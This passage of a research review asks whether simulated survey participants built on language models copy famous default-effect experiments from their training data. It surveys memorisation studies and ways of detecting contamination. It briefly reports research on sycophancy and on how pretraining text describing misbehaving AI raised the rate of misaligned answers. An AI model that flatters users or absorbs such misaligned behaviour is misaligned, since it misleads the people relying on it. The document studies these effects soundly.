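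The added line raised the chance of choosing the product by 9.9 percentage points for people, 37 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 31 for GPT-4o. Cherep and colleagues conclude that the models were more susceptible than people on every dimension they measured, but their own figures for these cues show that the effect was larger than in people for eight models and smaller for nine. The human estimate is imprecise because it comes from only 30 people.

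The models responded more consistently to customer ratings. A higher rating raised the chance of choosing a product by 5 points among people, which was not statistically significant, and by more than 20 points in 15 of the 17 models. When both products had the same rating and price, the added line had a much larger effect on the models, rising from 8 points to 48 for o3. There was no human comparison for these matched products. The result suggests that a model may decide almost entirely on one strong reason and follow a weaker cue only when there is no such reason.

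Information about the user can supply that reason. In a further test on six models, the effect of the recommendation almost disappeared when the prompt said that the user did not trust expert recommendations. This makes it more plausible that the twins showed a weaker default effect for green energy because their personas included answers about green values and spending.

### An early simulation of status quo bias

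Economists had simulated a bias related to the default effect before any of these studies. In 1988, William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser reported that people prefer an option when they learn it is the status quo. In one scenario, people divided a safety budget between cars and highways. Some read, for example, that the current budget gave 60% to car safety, and they could keep or change that split.

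Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, ran this scenario on five models. The first version of their paper, in 2023, used GPT-3. They created 24 personas, specifying each one's view on car and highway safety and whether the person owned a car. Each persona answered four versions of the question, each with a different split as the status quo. This would be difficult with people, who would probably notice what was changing, but the models had no memory of their earlier answers.

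All five models favoured the status quo. In the researchers' statistical model, the status quo label had a coefficient of 0.93 for GPT-4 and 0.32 for GPT-4o. If the four splits were otherwise equally attractive, labelling one the status quo would raise its chance of being chosen from 25% to about 46% for GPT-4 and about 31% for GPT-4o. Horton and colleagues believe that most well-known economics papers are almost certainly in the training data of such models. If so, a familiar experiment produced a strong effect in one model and a weak one in another from the same company. They do not give a human coefficient, so it is unclear which model was closer to people.

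### Why defaults work on people, and what could work on a model

The main causes psychologists have proposed for default effects in people are the effort of choosing, the recommendation a default seems to imply, and the use of the default as a reference point. These causes can operate together, and a model may reproduce the effect of one without sharing the cause.

Effort matters because departing from a default takes time and thought. In an experiment by the economist Steffen Altmann and co-authors, people were more likely to make no decision when their mental resources were scarce. The article *Nudges for Thinkers* argues, however, that people actively think about how to respond to a nudge and that researchers too often portray them as lazy.

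A model can answer "yes" as easily as "no" to a survey question, so taking the default saves it no effort. The prize game also provides evidence against effort-saving. When there was no default, GPT-4o Mini uncovered so many cells that it scored only 143 points, fewer than the 150 it would have earned by choosing at random. Yet it took the default every time one was available. If it did so to save effort, it should also have uncovered fewer cells in the games without a default.

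Reasoning in models is still loosely comparable to effort in people. Without intermediate reasoning, a model has little opportunity to compare the default with other options, much as a distracted person might not bother to compare them. GPT-5 and the models in the grocery shop took the default less often when they reasoned more. But more reasoning did not make the models in the shop resistant to every cue. They chose the product with the highest customer satisfaction slightly more often when they reasoned (98% of the time, up from 96%).

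A default can also imply a recommendation. People may assume that whoever set it thinks it is a sensible choice, and a model could infer the same from the text. The model may even give this hint more weight than people do, because developers train chatbots to follow instructions and to produce answers that users like. Cherep and colleagues suggested in 2025 that sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, might contribute to their results. In their 2026 article, they distinguish sycophancy from the effect they observed, since the cue in the prize game comes from the task and not from the user's opinion, but they note that in both cases models may be too ready to treat something in the prompt as an instruction.

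The implied recommendation is the most plausible cause of the overreaction. The prize game openly recommended its default, and in the resource games a number had more influence when the system suggested it. But this evidence is indirect, and Montero-Porras and colleagues say that their results cannot distinguish between following instructions, being influenced by any number in the prompt, and reproducing patterns in the training data. Gemini 1.5 Pro also fits this explanation less well. In the 2025 version of the prize study, it always declined the default at first unless the prompt included examples of human play, although it often went on to choose the default basket anyway.

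In the reference point explanation, people judge other options by what they would gain or lose compared with the default. Losses feel larger than gains of the same size, so giving up the default is unattractive. The online chapter *Nudges and Choice Architecture* traces this account to 1991 work by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. This account fits the finding that people wanted about twice as much money to give up green power as they would pay to get it.

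A model has nothing to lose, but it learned from the writing of people who dislike losses, so it could answer as they would. The simulated budget scenario fits this idea, since keeping the present split saved no effort and nobody recommended it. But the model might instead have treated the present split as a sign that officials had considered the matter and chosen well.

### What the exposure explanation must add

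In unfamiliar formats, models can respond to defaults too much, too little or about as much as people, and the same model can err in both directions. GPT-4.1, the model behind the twins, responded less than people to the default electricity supplier. But in ABxLab, a cue on a shopping page shifted GPT-4.1's choices by 30 percentage points, about three times as much as it shifted people's.

Exposure could still have strengthened the twins' default effect for organ donation. But explaining the overreaction elsewhere requires a second influence, such as a general tendency to follow hints in the prompt, and a reason why this tendency did not produce a strong default effect for green energy. Perhaps the question did not seem to recommend the existing supplier, or the personas provided stronger reasons for choosing a supplier. In either case, the model could show a small green energy effect even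 if it knew the experiment well.

Researchers could test this by adding a sentence to the green energy question saying that the town recommends the default supplier. This would make the text less like the published experiment, so familiarity alone gives no reason to expect a larger default effect, but the effect should grow if the twins mainly follow hints. Researchers could also remove the recommendation from the prize game and only preselect a basket. If the models then followed the default no more than people do, their earlier overreaction would have been mostly to the advice.

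## How could training data shape a simulated answer?

If exposure explains why the twins showed such a large default effect in the organ donation task, text about the experiment must have changed how the model answers the question. The model must have learned something from that text, the prompt must have evoked it, and the answer must have depended on it. Researchers have good evidence that models learn frequent content better, but it comes mostly from tests of facts and reasoning. They know much less about how such content affects a model's answers when it simulates a person.

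### How repetition makes text easier to reproduce

At each point in a training passage, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, or piece of text. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next more likely. The penalty for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it, so a token with a low probability causes a large adjustment. A sentence that appears in a thousand documents causes about a thousand adjustments in a similar direction, while a sentence that appears once causes only one, which later text may partly undo.

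*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of repetition by adding book passages, biographies and test questions to the training text of models with 1 or 8 billion parameters. The researchers chose at random which items to leave out and which to insert between 1 and 256 times. Without random assignment, it is hard to know whether a model memorised a sentence because it was frequent or because it was simple. The models memorised an item better when it made up a larger share of the training text, so a password that appeared once in a small collection was easier to recall than the same password appearing once in a large one. The models could also forget items that appeared only early in training.

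A famous experiment takes up a larger share of the training text than a little-known one because textbooks, lecture notes and news articles describe it, and these descriptions keep appearing as training goes on.

### Raw data, headline results and general regularities

What a model learns about an experiment depends on the kind of text that describes it. The table uses the organ donation experiment to show three kinds of content a model could learn.

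| Content | Example | What a model using it would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | A file with each participant's condition and answer | The published effect and the original spread of answers |
| Headline result | A sentence reporting that 82% agreed under opt-out and 42% under opt-in | The published effect, with no guide to the spread |
| General regularity | Many texts in which people leave things as they are | An effect in the right direction, even in new experiments, but of uncertain size |

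Raw data would shape a simulated answer most directly. Suppose the training text contained the opt-out question followed by each participant's answer, and 82% of those answers were "yes". The model would minimise its average penalty by giving "yes" a probability of 0.82, so its simulated participants would answer "yes" about as often as the real ones. A textbook sentence reporting the 82% trains the model to write "82%" when it discusses the experiment, but doesn't directly train it to answer "yes" 82% of the time.

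Headline results are far more common than raw data. A journal article may include a table of averages and a link to a data file, while the textbooks and articles that cite it usually repeat only the main finding. A model therefore has many more chances to learn the published effect than to learn how individual answers varied. This imbalance matters most when people answer with a number or on a scale, because the share of people who say yes fully describes the spread of answers to a yes-or-no question.

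*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) gave models from several companies the tasks from nine published experiments in operations management, which studies decisions such as how much stock to order. In one of the experiments, people had ordered too little of a high-profit product and too much of a low-profit one. As one would expect, the models often reproduced an experiment's main effect, but their answers had a different spread and shape from people's. The paper measured this gap with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one would have to move the simulated answers, on average, to match the human ones.

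The gap may also have causes other than exposure to headline results. Zhang and colleagues narrowed it by changing temperature and other sampling settings. These settings don't change what the model has learned, so at least part of the gap came from how they sampled the answers.

Larger replication projects also find that models do best on main effects. According to *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of published main effects in psychology but only 46% to 63% of interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. This may be because summaries of research mention interactions less often, but interactions are also harder to predict by reasoning. GPT-4's answers also sometimes showed a significant effect where the original study had found none. A model that recalled the published result would not make this mistake,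 so GPT-4 is more likely to have applied a general pattern where it did not hold.

### From a description to an answer

A headline result can only affect a simulated choice if the model turns a description of behaviour into the behaviour itself. Models can do this in some circumstances. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) recounts an experiment in which researchers further trained a model on descriptions of Pangolin, a fictional chatbot that speaks German. When they prompted the model to answer as Pangolin, it answered in German, although the prompt did not mention the language. Similarly, a model that has learned that people rarely change their donor status might keep the default when asked to answer as a person.

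*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested whether descriptions have this effect during pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from general text. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and varied how much of the text described AI systems behaving badly or well. Additional descriptions of bad behaviour raised the share of misaligned answers, meaning those that go against what people want from an AI system, from 45% to 51%, while additional descriptions of good behaviour lowered it to 9%. Answers also improved on questions for which the researchers had written no matching documents.

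So descriptions in training text can change what a model does, but the size of the change is hard to predict. Both experiments also tested how a chatbot behaves, which may differ from how a model simulates a person. A chatbot has one character to maintain, but when a model acts as a digital twin, what it has learned about people in general may interfere with the persona.

### A two-part model of a simulated effect

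A simple formula helps to separate recall from inference. It is an untested simplification, and the numbers below are only illustrative.

predicted effect = q × remembered effect + (1 − q) × effect inferred from the scenario

Here q is the chance that the prompt evokes the known study. The inferred effect is the effect the model would otherwise produce from the wording, the persona and general patterns.

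Suppose the remembered effect is 40 percentage points, as in the 2003 organ donation experiment, and the inferred effect is 4 points, about what people showed in 2025. If q is 0.9, the predicted effect is 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 4, or 36.4 points. If q is 0.1, it is 7.6 points. A change in wording that made the study harder to recognise could therefore turn a strong predicted default effect into a weak one, even if the inferred effect stayed the same.

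Researchers cannot work out q from the result of a simulation alone, because they do not know the inferred effect either. With the numbers above, the twins' effect of about 34 points would mean that q was about 0.83. But q would be 0.7 if the model would have inferred an effect of 20 points from the scenario alone, and it could be zero if the model would have inferred 34 points. To estimate q, researchers need either some other evidence that the model has seen the study or a version of the question that the model is less likely to recognise.

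Recall makes a simulation more accurate when the published result still holds and less accurate when it doesn't. In the green energy task, the published effect was 25 points and people in 2025 showed an effect of roughly 24, so twins that relied entirely on the published result would have been off by only about 1 point. The twins actually showed an effect of about 7 points. If the inferred effect was not negative, q could have been at most 0.28 (7 divided by 25).

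The formula also ignores the fact that each twin sees only one version of the question. A twin can't apply a remembered difference between conditions, so it would have to recall how often people agreed in its own condition. Under opt-out, 82% of people agreed in the 2003 study, but 88% of the twins did. Even if every twin that didn't recall the study agreed, q could be no more than about 0.67 for the overall rate to reach 88%. Sampling error could raise this limit to nearly 0.9. The limit doesn't apply if the model recalled something less exact, such as that nearly everybody stays a donor under opt-out.

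Whether a model recalls an answer or infers it matters for any claim that a simulation will work elsewhere. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) points out that if a model resembles people because the scenario was in its training data, it is harder to predict whether it will resemble them in related scenarios. In the formula, when q is high, a good match provides little evidence about the inferred effect, which is what a researcher depends on when the experiment is new.

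### Evidence that frequency matters

Early evidence came from arithmetic. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) counted how often numbers appeared in the Pile, a public collection of training text, and tested models trained on it. GPT-J-6B was more than 20 percentage points more accurate when multiplying by 24 than by 23, which is rarer. With two worked examples in the prompt, multiplication accuracy was 78 points higher for the most common tenth of numbers than for the least common tenth. For addition, where the model was more accurate, the gap was 17 points. These gaps may be partly due to some common numbers, such as 10 and 20, also being easy to calculate with.

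In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) tested whether relevant training documents cause a model to answer factual questions correctly. They counted the documents that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. BLOOM-176B answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. They then trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, once on the full text and once without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell most on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, which suggests that the documents caused the model's success.

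People who could read the background text did best on questions with few relevant documents, while models did worst on them, so the difficulty of the questions alone does not explain the models' errors. Kandpal and colleagues also found that when the subject and the answer rarely appeared together, the number of mentions of only one of them did not predict accuracy. By analogy, a model might learn nothing about the 2008 experiment from thousands of documents that mention green electricity unless they also mention the experiment's result.

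Frequency can matter even when a task has only one correct answer. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to decode ciphers that shift each letter a fixed number of places in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, which is common on the internet, GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. With a shift of 12, which is rare, it decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". The wrong answer is fluent English, so the model seems to have filled gaps in its decoding with probable words.

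McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

P(answer | prompt) ∝ P(prompt | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor on the right measures how well an answer fits the prompt, and the second measures how common the answer is in general. An answer's overall frequency matters only when the prompt leaves the model uncertain, because several answers then fit to some extent and the common ones have an advantage. McCoy and colleagues assume only that a system which predicts text well should behave as if it performed this calculation, not that a model actually does so.

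This principle could fit either a strong or a weak default effect in an altered experiment, unless somebody specifies which pattern is most common. Changed company names might make it harder for the model to identify the experiment, so it would rely more on common patterns. If the most common pattern is that people keep defaults, the twins should have shown a strong default effect for green energy, which they did not. If the most common pattern is that people who care about the environment choose green products, the personas would have mattered more and the default less.

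Training a model to reason reduces its dependence on frequency but does not remove it. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the same researchers tested o1, an OpenAI model that works through problems in steps. Its accuracy on a cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It sorted ordinary word lists about equally well in alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order, but when every word began with *i*, it did better at alphabetical order, the more common task.

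### Tracing answers to training text

Researchers can now search some training collections. *OLMoTrace* (2025) finds passages in the output of OLMo, a family of open models, that match the training text word for word. This works well for long answers but is much less useful when a simulated participant answers only "yes", because that word appears in many documents unrelated to organ donation.

*Generalization v.s. Memorization* (Wang, Antoniades and colleagues, 2024) used a looser kind of match, counting how often related phrases from a question and its answer appeared in the same document in the Pile. It then compared these counts with the probabilities that models gave the answers. The relationship was strongest for trivia questions, weaker for a test that mixes knowledge and reasoning, and not significant for translation. Larger models relied more on memorisation for trivia but generalised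 more in the other tasks. If recalling a published effect is like answering a trivia question, exposure to the study in training should strongly influence it. Working out how a particular person would react to an unfamiliar choice is more like reasoning, so exposure to any one study should matter less.

*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed models through training as they learned to answer questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Small models first chose whichever country the training text mentioned more often, then favoured the country in a particular position in the question. Given enough examples of the task, they finally learned to choose the correct one. When the researchers selected training text that mentioned countries about equally often, the early preference for common names became much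 weaker, which is evidence that the uneven frequencies caused it.

The same order appeared in larger OLMo-2 models, although only those with 13 and 32 billion parameters learned to compare countries by area. Even late in the small models' training, accuracy was higher when the correct country was also the more common one. A model can therefore learn the right method and still be influenced by fame. Similarly, a model that has learned a good deal about how people choose could plausibly still be biased towards a famous result.

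Most studies of finished models cannot separate the effect of training text from other influences. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) notes that this effect is mixed up with those of model size and training method. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) links the frequency of terms to how models represent facts internally, but makes no causal claim because training further models for comparison would cost too much. Experiments that changed the training text provide stronger evidence, but they measured memorised passages, factual answers and comparisons of countries, not how a simulated person responds to a default.

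### Attitudes in the training text

Research on political opinions is closer to simulated behaviour. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled large amounts of the text used to train three families of open models. They used other language models to judge whether each document supported or opposed positions on eight policy issues, such as environmental protection and migration. They also asked the trained models whether they agreed with 239 statements from European voting advice websites. The training text's positions on the issues correlated strongly with the models' positions (r = 0.88), in most cases even before developers trained the models to follow instructions.

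Positions were similar across the three collections of training text, so the correlation mostly reflects differences between issues. It does not show that a model trained on text with a different slant would give different answers. It also concerns how much a model's answers favor a policy, not how the model responds to an experiment. General support for organ donation would not by itself produce a default effect.

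### Do biases come from pretraining or later tuning?

After pretraining, developers usually tune a model on examples of instructions and good answers. A bias could come from either stage. If it came mainly from tuning, the number of pretraining documents that describe an experiment would matter less.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested this by tuning two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and, separately, on the other's. They repeated each combination with three random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples. They measured 32 biases, including loss aversion and a preference for the status quo. Each bias score compares a model's answers to a neutral question with its answers to one designed to trigger the bias. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the model showed the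 bias expected in humans.

The two models had developed some opposite biases. On one test of whether the believability of a conclusion distorts logical judgement, both scored close to zero before tuning. After their original tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. Swapping the tuning data did not reverse this difference, as it should have if the data had caused it. Most versions of OLMo stayed negative and most versions of T5 stayed positive.

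Across all the biases, models with the same pretraining resembled each other more than models with the same tuning data did. The researchers measured how well each grouping fit with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1. It was 0.104 when they grouped models by pretraining, 0.028 by tuning data and 0.014 at random, so even the pretraining groups were loose. The biases also varied with the random seed, which makes a single tuned model an unreliable guide to any one bias.

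Itzhak and colleagues used a tuning method that trains only a small set of added parameters, so they may have underestimated the effect of full tuning. But they found the same pattern in fully tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. A more important limitation for the exposure explanation is that OLMo and T5 differ in design and size as well as in pretraining text. The researchers also did not examine which documents mattered, if the text is responsible. A preference for the status quo could come from psychology papers that describe it or from millions of ordinary texts by people who have it.

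### When a model represents a concept but does not act on it

A model's choices may not depend on the relevant concept even if the model has learned it. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, examined this possibility with the realization effect, a finding about how people gamble after winning or losing. A paper loss is one a person could still recover, such as a fall in the price of shares they still hold. It becomes a realized loss when they settle it, for instance by selling. People tend to take more risk after a paper loss and less after a realized one.

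Walsh and Barkett described such situations to 25 models and asked for a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs and a preferred level of risk from 1 to 5. The models' answers depended on the size of the earlier gain or loss and on how the prompt described it, but not in the way people's answers do. Their wagers were higher after larger realized losses, whereas people become more cautious after realized losses.

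The researchers then examined the internal activity of one small model, Gemma 3 4B. They recorded its activity at one layer for 756 pairs of prompts that differed in whether an outcome was still open or settled. They then subtracted the average for open outcomes from the average for settled ones to get a direction along which the two kinds of prompt should differ. In new pairs, the settled version lay further along this direction 91% of the time. For prompts that also asked for a risky choice, the figure was 81%. The model's activity therefore contained information about whether a loss was settled.

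To find out whether the model used this information, the researchers pushed its activity along the direction while it answered. If its choices depended on the information, pushing towards "settled" and pushing towards "open" should have moved them in opposite ways. Instead, the average wager rose slightly in both cases, by 7 to 15 francs, and the median change in both wager and risk was zero at every strength of push. When asked outright whether an outcome was open or settled, the model was right only about 52% of the time, although a fault in some of those prompts makes this result less reliable.

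The experiment covers one model and one layer, and other layers might have had more influence on the choices. The direction might also reflect a general difference between open and closed matters rather than the specific idea that affects people's gambling. Still, the result shows how a model could contain information about a feature of an experiment without that feature determining its answer. Similarly, the twins' model might have recognised the green energy question as a test of defaults without this changing its answers. The two-part formula would then need a stricter definition of q, as the chance that the prompt evokes the study and the answer depends on it. More exposure to an experiment might make a model better at recognising it but do little to change its simulated choice.

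## How can one tell whether a model has seen an experiment?

Peng and colleagues suspected that GPT-4.1 had learned more about the organ donation experiment than about the green energy one, but did not test this. OpenAI does not publish its training text, so outside researchers have to infer whether a model has seen an experiment from what the model can recall, from publication and training dates, or from another model whose training text is public.

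### Asking the model what the study found

The simplest method is to give the model a study's title and ask for the result. *Priced Guidance* (2026), which tests whether models can generate research ideas, used this method to remove papers that the models could already describe. The researchers asked for each paper's problem, method and findings, and a second model scored the answer from 0 to 100 for agreement with the paper. They excluded a paper if any of their models scored 80 or more. They also removed subtitles from the titles, because a subtitle can give away the content, but a main title can do the same. A model that had never seen *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates* could still infer the result from the title.

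One can also ask the model for a study's numerical result, which is harder to guess. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7 to reanalyse the data of 180 published studies and compared its results with the original ones. The studies dated from 2009 to 2018, so the model might have remembered some of the results. In a separate test, the researchers gave it only each study's reference and main claim. They asked whether it knew the paper, what the paper had found and what the main test statistic was, and told it not to guess. They then compared the recalled and published effects using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

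An effect size within 0.05 of the published d counted as a sign of possible contamination, meaning that test material had entered the training data. The model identified 14 of the 180 papers as familiar, but none of the effect sizes it gave was even within 0.20 of the published value.

A tolerance of 0.05 is strict. The 40-point effect in the original organ donation experiment is a d of about 0.90, so a model would have to give an effect between about 38 and 42 points. The twins' effect in that task, from about 54% to 88%, is a d of about 0.81 and would not count as correct. A model that has learned only that the opt-out default roughly doubled agreement would be classed as not having seen the experiment, although what it learned could easily shape a simulated answer. A wider tolerance would detect less exact recall but would also accept more lucky guesses. If published effects were spread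 evenly between 0 and 1, a constant guess of 0.5 would be within 0.05 of one study in ten and within 0.20 of four in ten.

Holtdirk and colleagues also looked for signs of copying in the model's reasoning and found none. But they caution that exposure could still have helped, for example by making a claim easier to interpret, even if the model could not recall the effect size. A model may also have been trained on textbook descriptions of an experiment without associating them with the title of the original article.

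Telling a model not to guess may hide weak memories. *ReplicationBench* (2025), a test of whether AI agents can reproduce astrophysics papers, instead made models give their best guess for every result, without tools for running code. The models got fewer than 9% right, though the researchers warn that the true rate of contamination could be higher.

### Completing the text

A model may know the wording of a study without knowing its result. To test whether it knows the wording, researchers give it the beginning of a passage and check whether it continues word for word. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives the example of a well-known maths question containing the sentence "Jerica is twice Louis' age." If a model continues "Jerica is" with "twice Louis' age", it has very likely memorised the question.

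Even an exact continuation does not prove that the passage was in the training text. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained a model and collected 50-token passages that it could complete from the first 25 tokens. They deleted those passages from the training text and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed about 40% of them. Some passages had survived as near-duplicates or overlapping fragments, and others followed a pattern, such as counting, that the model could work out. When the researchers also deleted partial matches, the new model completed only about 1%. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with a small OLMo-2 model and found that many of the memorised passages were software licences and other boilerplate.

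Near-duplicates matter less to a social scientist, because a close copy of the organ donation question in a textbook also counts as exposure. Predictable wording is a bigger problem because questionnaires contain many stock phrases.

Researchers can also hide a detail and ask the model to restore it. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on four psychological questionnaires. On average, the models restored an item's hidden key word 39% of the time. When asked to write out an item from its number, they came no closer to its meaning than a general description of the trait would. But they named the trait that an item measures almost perfectly, with an average F1 score of 0.94 out of 1. GPT-4.1 restored 46% of key words and scored 0.99 on traits.

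Han and colleagues treat the trait scores as evidence of memorisation and compare them with random guessing. But someone who had never seen the questionnaire could tell that an item about being reserved measures extraversion. Similarly, a model that identifies the green energy question as a test of defaults may have inferred this from its wording. A better test would hide the original company names and ask the model to fill them in. A model might guess "EcoEnergy" for the clean supplier, but it would be unlikely to produce "Acon" for the cheap one unless it had seen the text.

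### Measuring how predictable the text is

A memorised passage becomes highly predictable after its first few words. *LogProber* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) uses this to detect contamination without asking the model anything. It adds up the log-probabilities the model gives to successive tokens of a question. The running total soon levels off if the model knows the text, but keeps falling if the text is new. LogProber converts the curve's shape into a score, and a score below 1 suggests contamination.

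Researchers tried the method on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. The most famous one asks for the price of a ball when a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together and the bat costs £1.00 more than the ball. For Llama 1, the original puzzles had an average score of −0.40, while new versions, such as one with a scarf and a hat instead of the bat and ball, scored 2.64.

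Yax and colleagues then trained copies of the model on the new puzzles in three ways.

| Training | Did the question become familiar? | Did accuracy rise? |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | Yes | Yes |
| Question only | Yes | No |
| Answer only, with the question given | No | Yes |

Whether a model recognises a question doesn't prove whether it had already seen the answer. With behavioural experiments, it could have seen only one of the two, because an online appendix may contain the questionnaire without the results, while a textbook summary often gives the results without the questionnaire.

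*Centaur* (2024), which presents a model of human behaviour in psychology experiments, used an earlier version of LogProber to check every experiment in its dataset for contamination. The check covered each prompt up to the first human choice and found no evidence of contamination. This makes it less likely that the underlying language model had memorised the prompts, but its training data could still have included descriptions of the findings. The method also requires the probabilities of the prompt's tokens, which many commercial services do not provide.

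### Three methods on one exam

Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, compared three methods on MMLU, a public multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They first searched the web for 513 of its questions and flagged a question if more than 30% of its eight-word sequences appeared in the search results together with the correct answer. They flagged 13.8% of the questions, which they consider a lower bound because a search engine does not cover everything in the training data.

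Next, they reworded 100 other questions and tested six models. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 54.5% when the new wording described key people and things indirectly instead of naming them. But indirect wording can make a question harder even for a model that has never seen it. GPT-4o's accuracy did not fall, perhaps because it had written the new versions.

Finally, they hid either a word of the question or one of the wrong answers and asked the models to restore it. They flagged a question if a model restored the exact word or at least half of the hidden answer, which happened for 72.5% of the questions on average. Reddy and Karmakar conclude that models have memorised most of the exam, but they compare the hidden-word results with a random choice from the whole vocabulary, and a knowledgeable reader could often fill the gap from the rest of the sentence. Newly written questions would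 have been a fairer baseline.

DeepSeek-R1 never restored a word or an answer exactly but partly restored 77% of the hidden answers. Reddy and Karmakar suggest that the model had stored the exam's content without its wording. However, it answered only 29% of the original questions correctly, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A fault in how the researchers' software read the model's answers could explain both results.

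Researchers can adapt all three methods to behavioural studies. They can search the web for a stimulus together with its published result, and hide details that nobody could infer. Rewording is harder to interpret because it can change people's choices, whereas it doesn't change the correct answer to an exam question.

### Dates, unpublished studies and web search

An easy check is to compare a study's publication date with the model's training cutoff. Publication after the cutoff suggests that the model has not seen the study, but only if no draft circulated earlier. If the study came out before the cutoff, we know only that the model had an opportunity to learn the result. For example, GPT-4.1 could hardly have learned the answers that Peng and colleagues collected in 2025, but it had ample opportunity to learn the results of the original default experiments.

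One can also compare versions of a model from before and after a study's publication. Powdthavee and Geiger (2026) did this in *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action*. They also asked the models directly about the data and checked whether models with more opportunity to see it did better. For 125 countries, the models estimated people's guesses about how many of their compatriots would contribute money to address climate change. The checks found little sign of memorised values, and the main experiment also provides good evidence against memorisation. A country's name would have been enough to retrieve a memorised figure but not to work one out, and when the prompt contained only the name, the correlation between the estimates and the survey results was between −0.12 and 0.10.

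Unpublished studies protect best against leakage, provided their results have not appeared anywhere online. But each study is no longer a useful test once later models can train on it. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* reports that GPT-4's predictions remained accurate for studies that were not public by its training cutoff, so a correct prediction is not by itself a sign of leakage.

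A model that can search the web can read a behavioural study published after its training cutoff, so the cutoff can't show that the model hasn't seen the experiment. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, tested agents that look up information while they answer medical exam questions. For 60 of 100 sampled questions, Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer. Another agent, Tongyi Deep Research, was right more than 95% of the time once it had found a leaked answer.

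Wang and colleagues recommend isolating the agent from pages that contain the test, recording every search and page visited, and keeping test questions private. A researcher simulating participants can usually just turn web search off.

### Searching the training text

Some developers publish their training text, so researchers can search it for an experiment. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) notes that this access also lets researchers verify every case in which a model reproduces its training text. But a search for exact wording misses paraphrases. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025), which searched for the texts of reading experiments this way, acknowledges that its method misses copies that differ slightly in form. It also had to search an open imitation of GPT-2's training text, because the original is not public.

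Researchers could count the documents that mention both a default experiment and its result, much as Kandpal and colleagues did for facts. They would then have to run the simulation on a model trained on those documents, and the findings might not apply to GPT-4.1.

Finding the experiment in the training text would not show that the model uses it. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* distinguishes between text a model can reproduce when researchers try to extract it and text it reproduces under ordinary prompts.

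### Does naming the experiment change the answer?

Researchers can test whether knowledge of an experiment can affect a model's answer by telling the model which experiment it is in. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, did this with five classic paradigms. The prompt either identified the experiment, for example as a replication of the Asch conformity experiment (the named condition), or presented the same task as a routine exercise (the blind condition). Each task also had a textbook version and a version with the same structure but invented content.

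In the conformity task, five scripted participants gave the same wrong answer about the length of a line before the model answered. The framing task described the same outcomes as gains or as losses. In the anchoring task, the model saw a number before estimating a quantity, and in the sunk cost task it decided whether to continue a failing project. In the minimal-group task, it divided points between its own group and another, where membership was based on something trivial.

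Bose combined these conditions with an agreeable persona, a disagreeable persona or none, and ran each combination 20 times with 8 to 12 items. The released data contain 41,904 trials. Bose ran the conformity task on Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and the other four tasks only on gpt-oss-120B. The table shows that model's results without a persona.

| Measure | People | Textbook, blind | Textbook, named | Invented, blind | Invented, named |
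|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity: followed the wrong majority | About 37% | 0% | 83% | 0% | 39% |
| Framing: difference in choosing the sure option | About 50 points | 2 points | 62 points | 2 points | 79 points |
| Anchoring: pull of the number, where 1 means adopting it | About 0.49 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| Sunk cost: difference in continuing | About 35 points | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimal groups: refused the task | No figure given | 14% | 24% | 19% | 10% |

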